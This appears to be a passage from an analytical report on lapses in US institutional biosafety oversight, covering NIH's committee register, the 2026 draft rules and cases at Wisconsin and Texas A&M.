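### Companies that left the register

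NIH had much less leverage over companies that did not take its money. In November 2006 the Sunshine Project complained about 40 private-sector committees that had refused its requests for minutes. Hammond reported what had happened by 1 September 2007:

| Outcome | Committees |
|---|---|
| Company supplied at least some minutes | 8 |
| Company took its committee off the NIH register and supplied no minutes | 17 |
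| Company said it had not received the requests | 5 |
| Company said it had suspended the research | 1 |
| NIH had not yet replied to the complaint | 9 |

So companies were about twice as likely to leave the register as to supply minutes. A company without NIH funding for recombinant DNA research can register voluntarily, perhaps to reassure its partners or neighbours, and by registering it agrees to release its minutes. If somebody asks for them and the company doesn't want to release them, it can withdraw. NIH has no funding to take away, and the company no longer has a duty under the Guidelines to answer.

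Withdrawals also make the register look better. Eight of the original 40 companies, or 20 percent, supplied minutes. If the 17 are excluded, the figure rises to 35 percent, although no additional company has released anything. A later survey of only registered committees would miss those that had left to avoid scrutiny.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company that deregistered its committee stopped reviewing its research altogether or kept a good committee and only wanted to protect its trade secrets. By Hammond's count, only five of the twenty largest independent biotechnology companies had a registered committee in 2006, and Merck, Pfizer and DuPont were among the larger firms that had once registered one but no longer took part. He also accused Battelle, a research contractor that received about $1.3 billion a year in federal grants, of registering and deregistering its committee "as a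 matter of convenience".

Universities can't easily do this, because few could afford to give up NIH funding for recombinant DNA research. But Hammond could not identify any case in which NIH had suspended an institution's funding for violations by its committee. Suspending all of a university's recombinant DNA research would punish hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong, so officials have good reason to avoid it, and universities can probably guess this. A compulsory re-evaluation like Virginia Tech's is a more credible threat because NIH can impose it without halting everyone's work.

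### Should the funder also be the regulator?

NIH argues that it is well placed to oversee the committees because it already examines the details of the research it funds. Jessica Tucker, who had led the NIH division responsible for biosafety policy, told Undark that NIH's mission is to fund research responsibly, and that "responsible" includes oversight. Her staff received thousands of emailed questions a year, and their discussions with committees about difficulties usually began with these emails. Staff could intervene when they found a problem, but NIH offered no audits or other proactive oversight. Tucker described its role as dealing with compliance issues "as they arise".

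This approach has some merit, because a university that expects help is more likely to admit a mistake than one that expects punishment. But a committee that never meets is unlikely to email NIH for guidance. In Hammond's time, the only regular report NIH required was a list of members with their résumés, and he found that some committees had stayed on the active roster for years without sending it. NIH began asking questions about the Venter Institute's committee only after an activist complained.

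Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that institutions have their own reasons to maintain strong committees, since a weak one can lead to many kinds of trouble. In her experience, institutions without strong programs are rare. Her argument is plausible for a university that has recently had an embarrassing accident, but it is harder to reconcile with the Venter Institute, which went years without a working committee and kept its NIH funding after admitting it.

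Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, thinks the problem is structural because the institution that carries out the research also assesses it, which gives the system an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest". He told Undark that lax oversight was the expected and even intended result of a program that was "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced". He wants binding rules, with an independent federal agency other than NIH to monitor and enforce them. David Gillum, past president of ABSA International, said many biosafety professionals would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't police research it conducts itself.

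"Intended" is too strong. The scientists who designed the system wanted self-governance, but I have seen no evidence that they wanted committees to be idle. "Voluntary" is only partly right, because the Guidelines bind any institution that wants NIH money for recombinant DNA research. Ebright's main point holds despite both objections. He has served on the Rutgers committee for twenty years and says it functions well, but that is consistent with his argument, since a conflict of interest can make failure more likely without making it inevitable. An outside agency could add a way to find the committees that don't work.

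Inspectors would not find everything. The chairman of the 2007 hearing pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had inspected a Texas A&M laboratory and reported only minor problems before Hammond exposed serious ones (hearing record published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce). But an inspector could probably identify a dormant committee in an afternoon, though deference would be much harder to detect.

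### What the 2026 draft would change

NIH announced the rewrite of its biosafety rules in September 2025. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the August 2026 draft, lists the agency's responsibilities, including ruling on the containment of certain high-risk experiments, responding to reports of accidents and publishing an annual summary of them. The list does not include audits of committees or routine site visits. The biosafety officer or another official at the institution would inspect laboratories. At least one biosafety professional surveyed by ABSA International had wanted NIH to build safety inspections into its grant awards and check whether each registered committee was effective.

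The most important change for enforcement is probably a new system of assurances. At present, an institution registers its committee and sends NIH annual updates. Under the draft, a senior official would have to promise in writing that the institution will comply, and no research covered by the policy could go ahead until NIH had approved this assurance. Approval would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. Where possible, the institution would have to include links to its committee's minutes, which universities have had to post online since June 2025. An NIH official who followed the links would quickly notice if a committee had not met, but the draft does not commit anyone to checking them.

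Institutions would also have to notify NIH of any research done without required committee approval, generally within 24 hours of discovering it, and later post a full report along with NIH's final response. If this rule had applied in 2005, the public could have read about the Venter Institute's nine projects on the institute's website. But an institution can report only violations it knows about, and the Venter Institute identified its violations only after NIH asked.

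The financial sanctions would be much the same as now, ranging from special conditions on a grant to termination. NIH adds that violations could affect an institution's future funding. The draft would also widen the conflict-of-interest rule, barring members from reviewing a project if they have a direct financial "or any other conflict of interest". Its definitions do not cover that phrase. A university could apply it to an untenured scientist reviewing the work of someone who will vote on his tenure, but doing so consistently might exclude many of the people who understand the research best.

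Companies without NIH funding could still leave. The draft policy would prevent some institutions from leaving, because it would cover any that receive NIH money, not only those funded for recombinant DNA research. It only encourages the rest to comply, and NIH has asked the public how it might persuade them.

In July 2026, the government issued a separate policy that is closer to what Ebright wants but covers a narrower class of work. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Borderline projects may remain eligible after extra review, including by an independent board, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Violators could lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five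 years. But the process still begins with the investigators who want to do the research and their institutions, who must attest that a proposal does not meet the definition, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The independent board may therefore never see a dangerous project that they have misjudged.

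## University of Wisconsin-Madison: an active committee and its prominent scientists

Unlike the Venter Institute, the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a committee that met and reviewed protocols. In 2005 and 2006 that committee allowed Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist in the School of Veterinary Medicine, to work with complete DNA copies of the Ebola virus genome at BSL-3. Hammond, who learned of the work from committee minutes, told Congress that the NIH Guidelines required BSL-4, the strictest containment level. The university did not have a BSL-4 laboratory.

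Kawaoka was one of the university's most valuable scientists. In late 2004, Wisconsin and the University of Pittsburgh competed for him with offers worth tens of millions of dollars in salaries, laboratories and staff, according to The Sunshine Project's *Ebola Error in Wisconsin Shows Lax Federal Biodefense Oversight* (2007). In that news release, Hammond asked whether the committee could realistically have vetoed Kawaoka's plans after the university had spent so much to keep him. The question is fair, but although the bidding war gave members a reason to defer, it doesn't show that they did.

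### The dispute over the Ebola DNA

Ebola carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and scientists make DNA copies because DNA is easier to study and alter. A copy can't infect anyone by itself, and Kawaoka's laboratory did not combine it with two proteins that would have let live virus grow. But a skilled person with the right other materials could use a complete copy to produce live Ebola. Some people could therefore reasonably consider the material fairly safe as it was, while others wanted the strictest containment because of what someone could make from it.

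The Guidelines were stricter. They required BSL-4 for complete copies of the genome, even in harmless bacteria, and allowed BSL-2 only for a fraction of the genome that could never produce a virus. NIH later explained that a complete copy is by definition not a fraction, and that a local committee could lower the containment only with NIH's authorization. On that reading, Wisconsin's committee could not approve the work at BSL-3 on its own authority, however good its scientific reasons.

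The mistake came to light when Kawaoka asked permission to work at BSL-2, a still lower level of containment. The university's biosafety officer, Jan Klein, sought advice from NIH, which replied that the work belonged at BSL-4. The university halted the work on 28 October 2006, and Kawaoka sent the projects to a BSL-4 laboratory in Winnipeg, Canada, and remained involved in them. This account comes from *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007) by CIDRAP News, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, which interviewed officials and drew on emails Hammond had published.

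James Tracy, the veterinary school's associate dean of research, told CIDRAP News that the university disagreed with NIH but quickly complied. He said the BSL-2 request was reasonable because scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the same material at that level. Rob Weyant, who directed the CDC's select agent program, partly supported him. The CDC did not regulate Ebola's genetic material, and its own researchers worked with it outside BSL-4 laboratories, though Weyant could not confirm that any did so at BSL-2.

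The NIH institute that funded the research did not respond to CIDRAP News, so the main evidence of NIH's position at the time is its advice to Klein. That advice was embarrassing for the agency because the grant explicitly included the work NIH was now ruling out, according to The Sunshine Project.

NIH later moved closer to the university's view of the science. In 2009 its national advisory committee concluded that scientists could safely handle complete copies in a harmless strain of bacteria at BSL-2, though it still worried about misuse. NIH then allowed one scientist at its own Rocky Mountain Laboratories to do so with added security. A letter from NIH (2016) gave an investigator at Boston University similar permission, which did not extend to anyone else. Wisconsin's committee had therefore chosen a stricter level than NIH eventually accepted for some of this work, but it had done so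 without permission. The 2009 decision also may not cover everything Kawaoka's laboratory was doing.

The Sunshine Project conceded that the degree of danger was "scientifically debatable". Some later accounts overstate the lapse. Medical Xpress (2014), for example, described the halted project as a study of Ebola virus at BSL-3, which would have been far more dangerous than working with the DNA alone.

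### The influenza research

Kawaoka became much better known in 2011, when he and Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily among ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for humans. They hoped to learn how to prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus could start one if it escaped by accident or a terrorist used it. In a presentation, the university's associate dean for research policy listed two campus bodies that had reviewed the research for safety and possible misuse, the biosafety committee and a separate Biosecurity Task Force (Mellon, 2012).

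In July 2012 the university reviewed a plan by Kawaoka to build a virus resembling the 1918 pandemic strain from genes circulating in birds. It concluded that the project met none of the seven federal criteria for dual-use research of concern, and reached the same conclusion when it reviewed his progress report that November. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute concerned with such research, disagreed in February 2013 and required the university to write a plan for reducing the risks. Two experts the journal *Nature* consulted sided with NIAID. A third, Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai Hospital, said the episode showed that the vetting system worked, according to CIDRAP News' *Controversy simmers over GOF flu research in Wisconsin*.

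Medical Xpress attributed the light early oversight to the biosafety committee, but CIDRAP News attributed the assessment only to the university, and the task force may have made it. Either way, this was the second time a federal agency had taken a stricter view of Kawaoka's work than his university. The two disagreements are some evidence that the university was too easy on him, but they would be better evidence with data on how often NIH overruled Wisconsin's reviews of less prominent scientists.

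In November 2013 Kawaoka's laboratory had two accidents with altered H5N1 viruses, a spill and a needle prick a week apart. Neither was likely to infect anyone, but NIH discovered that the university planned to quarantine workers at home even after high-risk exposures. Kawaoka had told NIH earlier that year that he had access to a "designated quarantine apartment". The university later attributed the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between him and its administrators. NIH threatened to suspend or end his grant, and the university agreed to a new quarantine plan. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022), which drew on 18 years of accident reports to NIH, found no other case in which the agency had threatened to withhold funding.

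Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, told The Intercept that the political controversy had driven NIH's reaction, which NIH denied. She also called Kawaoka one of the most compliant investigators she had worked with. She may well be right, but a cooperative scientist with a good record is easy to trust, and before the accidents apparently nobody had compared his statement about the apartment with the university's plan.

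### A member who voted no

Thomas Jeffries, a microbiologist and emeritus professor, joined the committee in January 2013. He had retired from a federal forestry laboratory in Madison the year before and owned a biofuels company. In June 2014 he told the Wisconsin State Journal that Kawaoka's influenza studies were making a pandemic more likely, and that he had voted against the proposals in committee. He also pointed out that most members worked for a university that relied on grants like Kawaoka's, according to CIDRAP News. The press reports do not give vote tallies, so it is unclear whether anyone else voted against the proposals.

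Jeffries thought the laboratory's physical containment was satisfactory, but he wanted Kawaoka to weaken the viruses genetically so that they could not spread among people if they escaped. Kawaoka answered that results from weakened viruses might not apply to real ones. Jeffries also wanted a formal, quantitative comparison of the research's risks and benefits.

Susan West, who chaired the biosafety committee, and Timothy Yoshino, who chaired the task force, replied for the university that Jeffries had declined a tour of the laboratory and had not asked to see its safety protocols and records. They wrote that he "has not lived up to his responsibility as a committee member". They also said that his suggestion that members might favour projects for the university's financial benefit showed a basic misunderstanding of the committee. The university added in *UW’s important influenza research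 conducted safely* (2014) that campus and federal officials inspected the laboratory regularly, sometimes without notice.

Jeffries told CIDRAP News that he had turned down the tour because he was leaving on a trip the next day, and that seeing the building would not have changed his mind. He said he had studied the research in detail and questioned Kawaoka at a meeting. He noted that West, Yoshino and Kawaoka all belonged to the School of Veterinary Medicine, and compared this to a journal asking a scientist to review a manuscript from his own department. But he thought West and the other members took their jobs very seriously.

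The university had the stronger argument on one point. Jeffries complained that he had not been told about a study of the 2009 pandemic flu virus at BSL-2, but West and Yoshino said the university had lowered the containment for that virus more than four years earlier, well before he joined. The tour was a weak answer to his main objection, since a visitor can't judge whether the experiment is worth the risk by looking at a laboratory's airlocks.

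West and Yoshino said that federal experts considered the research's potential impact on public health, while the committee checked that scientists handled the organisms safely and followed the rules. If the other members accepted this division of labour, they could have voted yes without deferring to Kawaoka, because they thought Jeffries's question was for the federal experts to answer. But it probably matters that Jeffries, who objected publicly, was retired and had his own company. A younger scientist who watched the chair publicly rebuke him would have had good reason to keep quiet.

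Outsiders can see only part of how the committee handles such disagreements. Under its policy, the committee votes on its replies to public comments and forwards the comments and replies to NIH (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2020). It invited the public to attend a December 2025 meeting by video but reserved dual-use review and some protocols for a closed session (Ladd and Kutz, 2025). State law permits closed sessions to protect security and proprietary information. Some of this secrecy is surely justified, but it also means that the public is least likely to hear members discuss the most contentious research.

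### The professor who lost his laboratory

The university did punish another professor at the veterinary school. Gary Splitter had been on the faculty for nearly 32 years and studied *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a rarely fatal disease that can produce flu-like symptoms for months. During a routine inspection in August 2007, the CDC found that his laboratory had made antibiotic-resistant strains without approval from the university or the government. The resistance could have made an infected worker harder to treat.

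By January 2008 the university had closed the laboratory, begun an investigation and destroyed the bacteria. On 29 January 2010 the provost, Paul DeLuca, told Splitter that he had lost his laboratory and research privileges for five years, counted from 12 December 2008, when the university restricted his access to his BSL-3 laboratory. Splitter could still teach, analyse data and write papers. DeLuca called the punishment rare, according to Ziff and Seely's *UW-Madison professor barred from lab for potentially dangerous experiments* (2010). The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Wisconsin professor suspended for unauthorized research* (2010) reported that the university paid a $40,000 federal fine.

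Splitter blamed his students and the university. He told AVMA that he knew a graduate student had made one of the strains, but had thought the work was unrestricted because doctors do not treat brucellosis with the antibiotic it resisted. He said he learned only after the inspection that the added gene also protected the bacteria against a drug doctors do use. He attributed another resistant strain to a postdoctoral researcher who had since left. Inside Higher Ed quoted him as calling the affair "a major meltdown by the university", which he said had failed to train his students. DeLuca wrote that his explanation "lacked credibility", and officials found that the students and the postdoctoral researcher were not at fault. Splitter did not appeal, citing the cost.

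His complaint about training had some basis, since dvm360, a veterinary magazine, reported that the fine was for failing to train faculty, staff and students properly in the new federal rules. He also criticized the biosafety committee for not requiring details of every genetic alteration. He was in a position to know, because he had served on the committee from August 2003 to February 2006 and helped review precautions for research on the 1918 flu and tuberculosis. Federal regulators contended that his laboratory's violations began during that time, according to *Suspended UW researcher served on biosafety panel*, the university's summary of a press report. His term also overlapped with the Ebola work, though it is not known how he voted on it.

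The case shows that the university could impose a career-damaging penalty on a senior professor, but it is weaker evidence that the committee could refuse approval to one. Federal inspectors found the violation, the provost chose the punishment, and the university faced a fine under select agent law. Splitter went ahead without approval, whereas Kawaoka had asked for approval and received it. A university may punish people for bypassing its committee even if the committee approves almost everything it reviews.

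### Explaining the Ebola approval

No direct evidence has emerged that committee members deferred to Kawaoka in 2005, such as a member admitting to unspoken doubts or a stricter decision on a junior scientist's similar work. The university's handling of the BSL-2 request counts somewhat against deference, because a university determined to please its star could have granted it. Instead, Klein asked NIH, and Wisconsin lost the project to Winnipeg. But Klein was a professional safety officer, so Klein's caution is weak evidence of how free Kawaoka's fellow professors felt to object.

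An honest misreading of the rule is more plausible if people with no reason to favour Kawaoka made the same mistake. NIH funded the project without noticing a problem, and CDC scientists worked with similar material outside BSL-4. Hammond also saw signs of comparable work at Tulane University, which had no suitable laboratory either, but Tulane refused about half a dozen requests to clarify its work. If Tulane's committee did approve the same thing for a less famous scientist, Kawaoka's fame would look much less important.

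However, the choice of BSL-3 fits this explanation poorly, because the Guidelines specified BSL-4 for a complete copy and BSL-2 for a permanently defective fragment. Members may have thought the DNA qualified for BSL-2 and added a level as a precaution, or they may have accepted the laboratory that Kawaoka already had. A record of their reasoning would help settle this, but Hammond reported only their decision.

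The committee may also have relied on Kawaoka's own assessment of how dangerous his work was. His laboratory had developed its own methods for studying parts of Ebola outside BSL-4, so he probably understood the risks better than anyone else on campus. Even a member willing to refuse him could have lacked the knowledge to challenge his assessment. Kawaoka's application would show whether the committee had adopted his reasoning, and its correspondence would show whether it consulted an outside virologist, as Zach Adelman did at Virginia Tech when nobody there was familiar with a pathogen. The emails made public so far are about Klein's later question to NIH, not the original approval.

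The most likely explanation seems to be that the committee depended on Kawaoka's expertise and read the rule loosely. This could have happened without anyone suppressing a doubt, and it fits the university's insistence, even after NIH had ruled, that the work did not need BSL-4. But deference is hard to rule out because the most eminent applicant is often also the best informed. A researcher could try to separate deference from dependence on expertise by comparing how the committee treated famous scientists in fields its members knew well with how it treated obscure ones in fields they didn't. If the famous scientists still had an easier time, the members' ignorance could not be the whole explanation.

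## Texas A&M: the unreported Brucella and Coxiella exposures

Gary Splitter lost his laboratory at Wisconsin after federal inspectors found unapproved *Brucella* strains during a routine visit. Texas A&M University studied the same bacteria. Inspectors visited in February 2006, thirteen days after a researcher had caught brucellosis there, but did not discover the unauthorized experiment that had infected her. The university did not tell regulators about her illness until April 2007, six months after Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project asked to see its accident records.

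Two detailed accounts come from the October 2007 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce at which Hammond testified. One is GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony by investigators who had visited the university twice. The other is the sworn testimony of Eddie Davis, the university's interim president. Davis took office in December 2006, so he had to rely on other people for much of what he said about earlier events.

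### How the researcher became infected

*Brucella*, a select agent, infects both livestock and people. Texas A&M had studied it for decades because brucellosis was a serious problem for the state's cattle. On 9 February 2006, a research associate in the laboratory of Thomas Ficht, a professor of veterinary pathobiology, infected animals with *Brucella* using a Madison chamber, a device that exposes test animals to airborne microbes. The associate had borrowed the chamber from a group that used it to study tuberculosis, and one of that group's researchers came along because she knew how to operate it.

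After the experiment she cleaned the chamber, using the precautions she would have used for tuberculosis. People usually catch tuberculosis by breathing it in, so she wore a respirator, but her protective glasses did not fit tightly. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that she was infected this way. Federal rules required training in each select agent before anyone worked with it, but GAO found that she had received none for *Brucella*.

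A congressman asked Davis whether she was a student. GAO reported that she had a doctorate in medical sciences and had directed a BSL-2 laboratory for five years, and that many people considered her highly competent. Her long experience with tuberculosis may have made her too confident.

She first felt ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had the flu. When the symptoms persisted, an infectious disease specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood, and only then did she remember the *Brucella*. The state's public health laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April 2006, 66 days after the exposure. (GAO counts 62 days, but its own dates are 66 apart.)

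By then she was seriously ill. CDC officials thought that if she had not remembered the experiment, the infection might have spread to her central nervous system or the lining of her heart. People rarely catch brucellosis from one another, so the public was in little danger, and tests found no infection in the others present. She recovered and went back to work.

### The missing report

The law required the university to tell regulators immediately about a worker's exposure to a select agent. By Davis's account, Ficht promptly told the university's biosafety officer, who did not notify CDC's select agent program. CDC did receive the test result, because the county health department entered it in a public health database that automatically forwarded it to the state and to CDC, according to testimony published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. But the officials who regulated the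 laboratory did not know about the illness.

The biosafety officer may not have known what to do. He told GAO that he was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training, and that the university had asked him to take on the extra job when his predecessor retired. The university had also made him an alternate to its responsible official, who answers to regulators for its select agents, but he did not know what duties this involved. Davis attributed the missing report to human error, made worse by a lack of adequate procedures and backup checks.

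Human error is a plausible explanation for what happened in the spring of 2006, but a weaker one for what happened in November. Hammond had asked in October for incident reports involving hazardous microbes, and in November the university gave him a document showing a single incident related to brucellosis. That same month, GAO investigators met all the key officials who knew about the unreported exposures and asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent. The officials did not disclose any exposures. They may have misunderstood the question, or some may have assumed that a colleague would answer it, but it is hard to see how all of them could have innocently forgotten a serious infection from earlier that year.

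The biosafety officer told investigators in August 2007 that he had looked into the infection and written a report. The report he supplied was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy. Somebody could have updated an old file without changing the date, but the document still can't show that he investigated the infection at the time.

In April 2007 the university found more records of the infection, notified CDC and gave the records to Hammond. Davis presented this as a prompt disclosure once the university discovered its mistake. GAO gave much more of the credit to Hammond's group, which had demanded the records. The November document supports GAO's version, because it shows that someone at the university had located a record of the incident five months before anyone told CDC.

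CDC responded on 20 April by halting all *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all work with aerosolized select agents at the university. On 30 June it extended the order to all select agent work on campus, the first time it had imposed such an order on a whole institution. An 18-member team arrived on 23 July for a full review and issued its report on 31 August.

The university agreed in February 2008 to pay $1 million to settle the violations. By late September 2007, the federal government had imposed a total of $837,000 in civil penalties on ten institutions under the select agent rules, according to figures CDC gave the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

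### The unauthorized work

An institution that wants to study a select agent must register with the government, describe the procedures it will use and obtain approval for each person with access. The February experiment at Texas A&M broke the rules on both procedures and access.

CDC had not authorized the university to spray *Brucella* into the air. When an institution asked to add a significant new procedure, CDC carried out an extra inspection. If the university had applied, inspectors might have asked who would operate the borrowed chamber and whether they had the right training and eye protection.

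According to GAO, the infected researcher was not approved to work with *Brucella*. At the hearing, Davis described her as an "authorized person" observing the use of the equipment, and university staff told GAO that she had an escort. CDC replied that an escort made no difference because she had helped with the chamber during the experiment. Her usual research was on the tuberculosis bacterium, which is not a select agent, so it would not have required this kind of approval.

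Davis argued in his written testimony that the rule on access was confusing. It covered anyone able to gain possession of a select agent, and he asked whether that included someone who only watched an experiment. The rules also allowed people without approval to do routine cleaning under escort, if the work was unrelated to select agents. His question was reasonable, but it doesn't help the university much, because the exposed worker cleaned a chamber that had just contained *Brucella*. It would be very hard to call that work unrelated to a select agent.

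CDC's later investigation found that other people had entered the laboratories without approval and that researchers had done other unapproved experiments. Some vials and animals were also missing, which may reflect bad records rather than theft or escape. CDC told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it had followed up every report of a lost or stolen select agent in the country since 2003 and had not confirmed any loss or theft.

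The inspectors who came on 22 February 2006 recorded 47 departures from the requirements, but none of these violations. They could not have discovered the infection, because the researcher did not yet know she had it. (The conclusion of GAO's testimony dates this inspection to April, when she was already ill, but the rest of the testimony gives the February date.) The inspectors had a better chance of discovering the aerosol experiment, done less than two weeks earlier.

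Sushil Sharma, who helped lead GAO's investigation, told the hearing that CDC's inspections relied on documents and on people reporting the facts honestly. Rob Weyant, the head of CDC's select agent program, said his staff had the authority to inspect without warning but generally did not. He declined to discuss details of the Texas A&M case because CDC had referred it to a federal inspector general.

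### Does a rise in antibodies prove an exposure?

The university's other unreported cases involved *Coxiella burnetii*, a bacterium that causes Q fever and is also a select agent. Only about half the people it infects become noticeably ill, so Texas A&M regularly tested the blood of staff who worked with it. The tests measured each person's titer, or level of antibodies against the bacterium. A titer above the person's baseline suggests that they have been exposed, but does not show where or exactly when.

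Three workers in one laboratory had raised levels, though none became ill. GAO dates the university's failure to report exposures to 2006, but CDC did not receive a report of these cases until 24 April 2007. According to GAO, CDC inspectors found the results in clinical records during the investigation that followed the *Brucella* disclosure, and the university then submitted the required form. Davis said university staff had found the results themselves after the inspectors left, and had reported them out of caution though it was not clear they had to. GAO's account is probably safer to follow, since Davis had an obvious interest in showing that the university had begun volunteering information.

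The university then started to doubt that the exposures had happened on its premises. One of the workers had recently arrived from a clinical laboratory in China where *Coxiella* was present. Another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier and to have had high readings ever since, although the readings varied. But CDC officials believed the workers had been exposed at Texas A&M.

These are reasonable objections to treating one high reading as proof. But the university could have largely avoided the dispute over the new employee by testing a blood sample taken before the person started work. If the level was already high, the exposure probably happened in China, and if it rose afterwards, it most likely happened at Texas A&M. The other worker's fluctuating readings could mean either repeated exposure or an imprecise test. Experts told GAO that many of these tests had not been validated,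 and that the results were hard to interpret because they varied with the microbe, the person and the testing laboratory.

For a while the university reported every new case of raised antibodies. Then it stopped, and told CDC that it would count a raised level as an exposure only once the worker had symptoms. CDC officials replied that waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker's life and, if the disease was contagious, other people.

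CDC's argument was much stronger on this point. If only half of infected people show signs of Q fever, the university's definition would miss about half of the infections, along with every exposure that did not lead to one. It would also make the regular blood tests nearly useless for reporting, because their main advantage is detecting exposures in people who feel well.

The university was right that the rules were unclear. They required a report of any "occupational exposure" but did not define the term, as Davis pointed out to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. CDC agreed that it needed clearer definitions and was drafting new guidance. Davis also said at the hearing that the university would report anything it suspected was an occupational exposure. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's testimony the same day that the university had stopped reporting raised antibodies, unless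 it no longer suspected that they indicated exposures.

None of this excuses the year-long failure to report the *Brucella* exposure. The worker caught brucellosis after cleaning *Brucella* out of a chamber, which is an exposure under any sensible definition, and Davis did not claim otherwise.

### What the biosafety committee knew

Texas A&M required its institutional biosafety committee to approve all research with infectious agents, according to Davis's written testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The biosafety committee should therefore have reviewed the *Brucella* experiment, even if the bacteria were not genetically altered and the NIH Guidelines did not apply. No witness said whether the biosafety committee had reviewed it.

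The committee may have approved Ficht's research on *Brucella* in general without being asked to consider the aerosol work. That would fit the use of a borrowed chamber, which the researchers may have seen as a minor change of equipment. The committee could then have reviewed the protocol carefully and still had no chance to stop the experiment. Alternatively, the members may have approved the aerosol work without checking whether CDC had authorized it. That would be a failure of review, possibly caused by deference to an established professor or by ignorance of the select agent rules.

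It is also unclear whether the committee knew about the infection afterwards. Sharma seemed to imply that its minutes recorded the exposure. He described the NIH requirement to keep minutes, said that somebody had documented the exposure, and credited the Sunshine Project with obtaining and reviewing the records. But Davis said that Hammond had asked for incident reports, and that university staff looked for them by searching electronic files for keywords. He did not mention committee minutes.

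Davis's account is more specific and seems more likely to be right. GAO's prepared testimony says only that a watchdog group found the lapse by chance while reviewing unrelated documents. The testimony cites Hammond's *Mandate for Failure*, published in October 2004, sixteen months before the infection, so the citation may identify the group but can't show that the committee's minutes mentioned the case. Nobody at the hearing said that the minutes mentioned the Q fever results either.

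The minutes from spring and summer 2006 could show much of what the members knew. If they discussed the infection and nobody asked whether CDC had been told, they share the blame for the missing report. But they could hardly have deferred to anyone about the infection if the biosafety officer never told them about it.

The case is therefore strong evidence that a university can fail to report a serious laboratory infection for a year, even when several of its officials know about it. It is only weak, indirect evidence of collegial deference. Some of the conditions for deference were present. An inexperienced safety officer had to oversee professors with well-established research programs, and one of the four professors in charge of the select agent research laboratories was also an associate dean for research. But no witness described a member holding back an objection, and there is no sign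 that Ficht wanted to hide the infection, since he told the biosafety officer about it himself.

GAO concluded more broadly that the case highlighted the inherent weaknesses of oversight based on self-policing. The case shows how much the system depended on a few people inside the institution, but one university can't establish how common such failures were, and GAO's experts acknowledged that nobody knew. Two years later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that some aspects of federal oversight still relied on laboratories to monitor themselves and report their own incidents. GAO recommended that the responsible departments address specific problems with that oversight, and they agreed.

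### Why laboratories keep quiet about accidents

There was little research in 2007 on why institutions fail to report accidents, but GAO described several likely reasons. A report can bring bad publicity and scrutiny from the funding agency, which might suspend the research or provide less funding in future. People also tend to assume that a worker who catches an infection in the laboratory was careless, so the worker may be as reluctant as the employer to make it public.

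Texas A&M had another reason not to report the infection, because an honest report would have revealed that the university had done an aerosol experiment without permission and had let someone without approval take part. There is no evidence that this was why nobody reported it, and an untrained biosafety officer may not have recognized the violations. But many serious accidents probably involve a broken rule, so other institutions are likely to have the same reason not to report them.

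Several witnesses at the hearing wanted a system that did not punish people for coming forward. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, recommended aviation as a model, because airlines can report incidents without fear of regulatory action and investigators look for common causes. She wanted laboratories to report near misses as well as infections, and thought that institutions as well as individuals might need anonymity. She made an exception for accidents that endangered the surrounding community, which would need separate reporting rules. Davis also supported no-fault reporting, according to the record published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

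Texas A&M's experience partly supports this idea. As Davis pointed out, CDC suspended all the university's select agent research shortly after the university reported the Q fever results. Another university with ambiguous blood tests could easily have concluded that reporting them was a mistake. A no-fault system might also produce many more reports of small errors, which researchers could use to prevent worse ones. If the operators of other aerosol chambers had heard in 2006 that *Brucella* could get past loose glasses and infect a cleaner, they could have bought better goggles cheaply.

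But such a system would probably have helped less in the *Brucella* case itself. A promise not to punish the university for the accident might not have covered the unauthorized experiment, and it would not have helped an officer who did not know that he had to report anything. The university would also have been under much less pressure to change if the public had seen only an anonymous summary. Hammond could pursue Texas A&M because Texas law entitled him to its records, and Congress could question its president because the university's identity was public.

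These proposals could be combined with penalties for failing to report. When the chairman asked Gronvall whether she objected to punishing laboratories that failed to report, she replied that reporting should be the norm and that failing to report should be something people don't want to do. Her answer seems sensible, but penalties will deter only institutions that expect to be found out. At Texas A&M, it took a persistent outsider to uncover the infection, which had not come to light through the routine inspection or GAO's direct question.

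### What changed afterwards

The university dismissed its biosafety officer and, at the time of the hearing, was looking for a scientist with experience in biological compliance to replace him. The new officer would also be the responsible official for select agents and would report to senior management. Combining the jobs should prevent a report from getting lost between two people, but it also makes the university depend heavily on one person. This is a little odd, given that Davis had blamed the original failure partly on a lack of backup checks.

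Davis told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he had brought in Claudia Mickelson, a compliance expert from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as a specialist in the kind of documentation that financial regulators require of companies. CDC's review had persuaded him that the university's compliance office did not understand what was happening in the laboratories. Staff were receiving training in the particular microbes they handled. The university had also written about 900 pages of a new application to CDC, and planned to reopen only two of its four select agent research laboratories at first. Davis endorsed a GAO recommendation to tell local doctors which microbes the laboratories studied. With that information, the infected researcher's illness might not have been diagnosed as flu at first.

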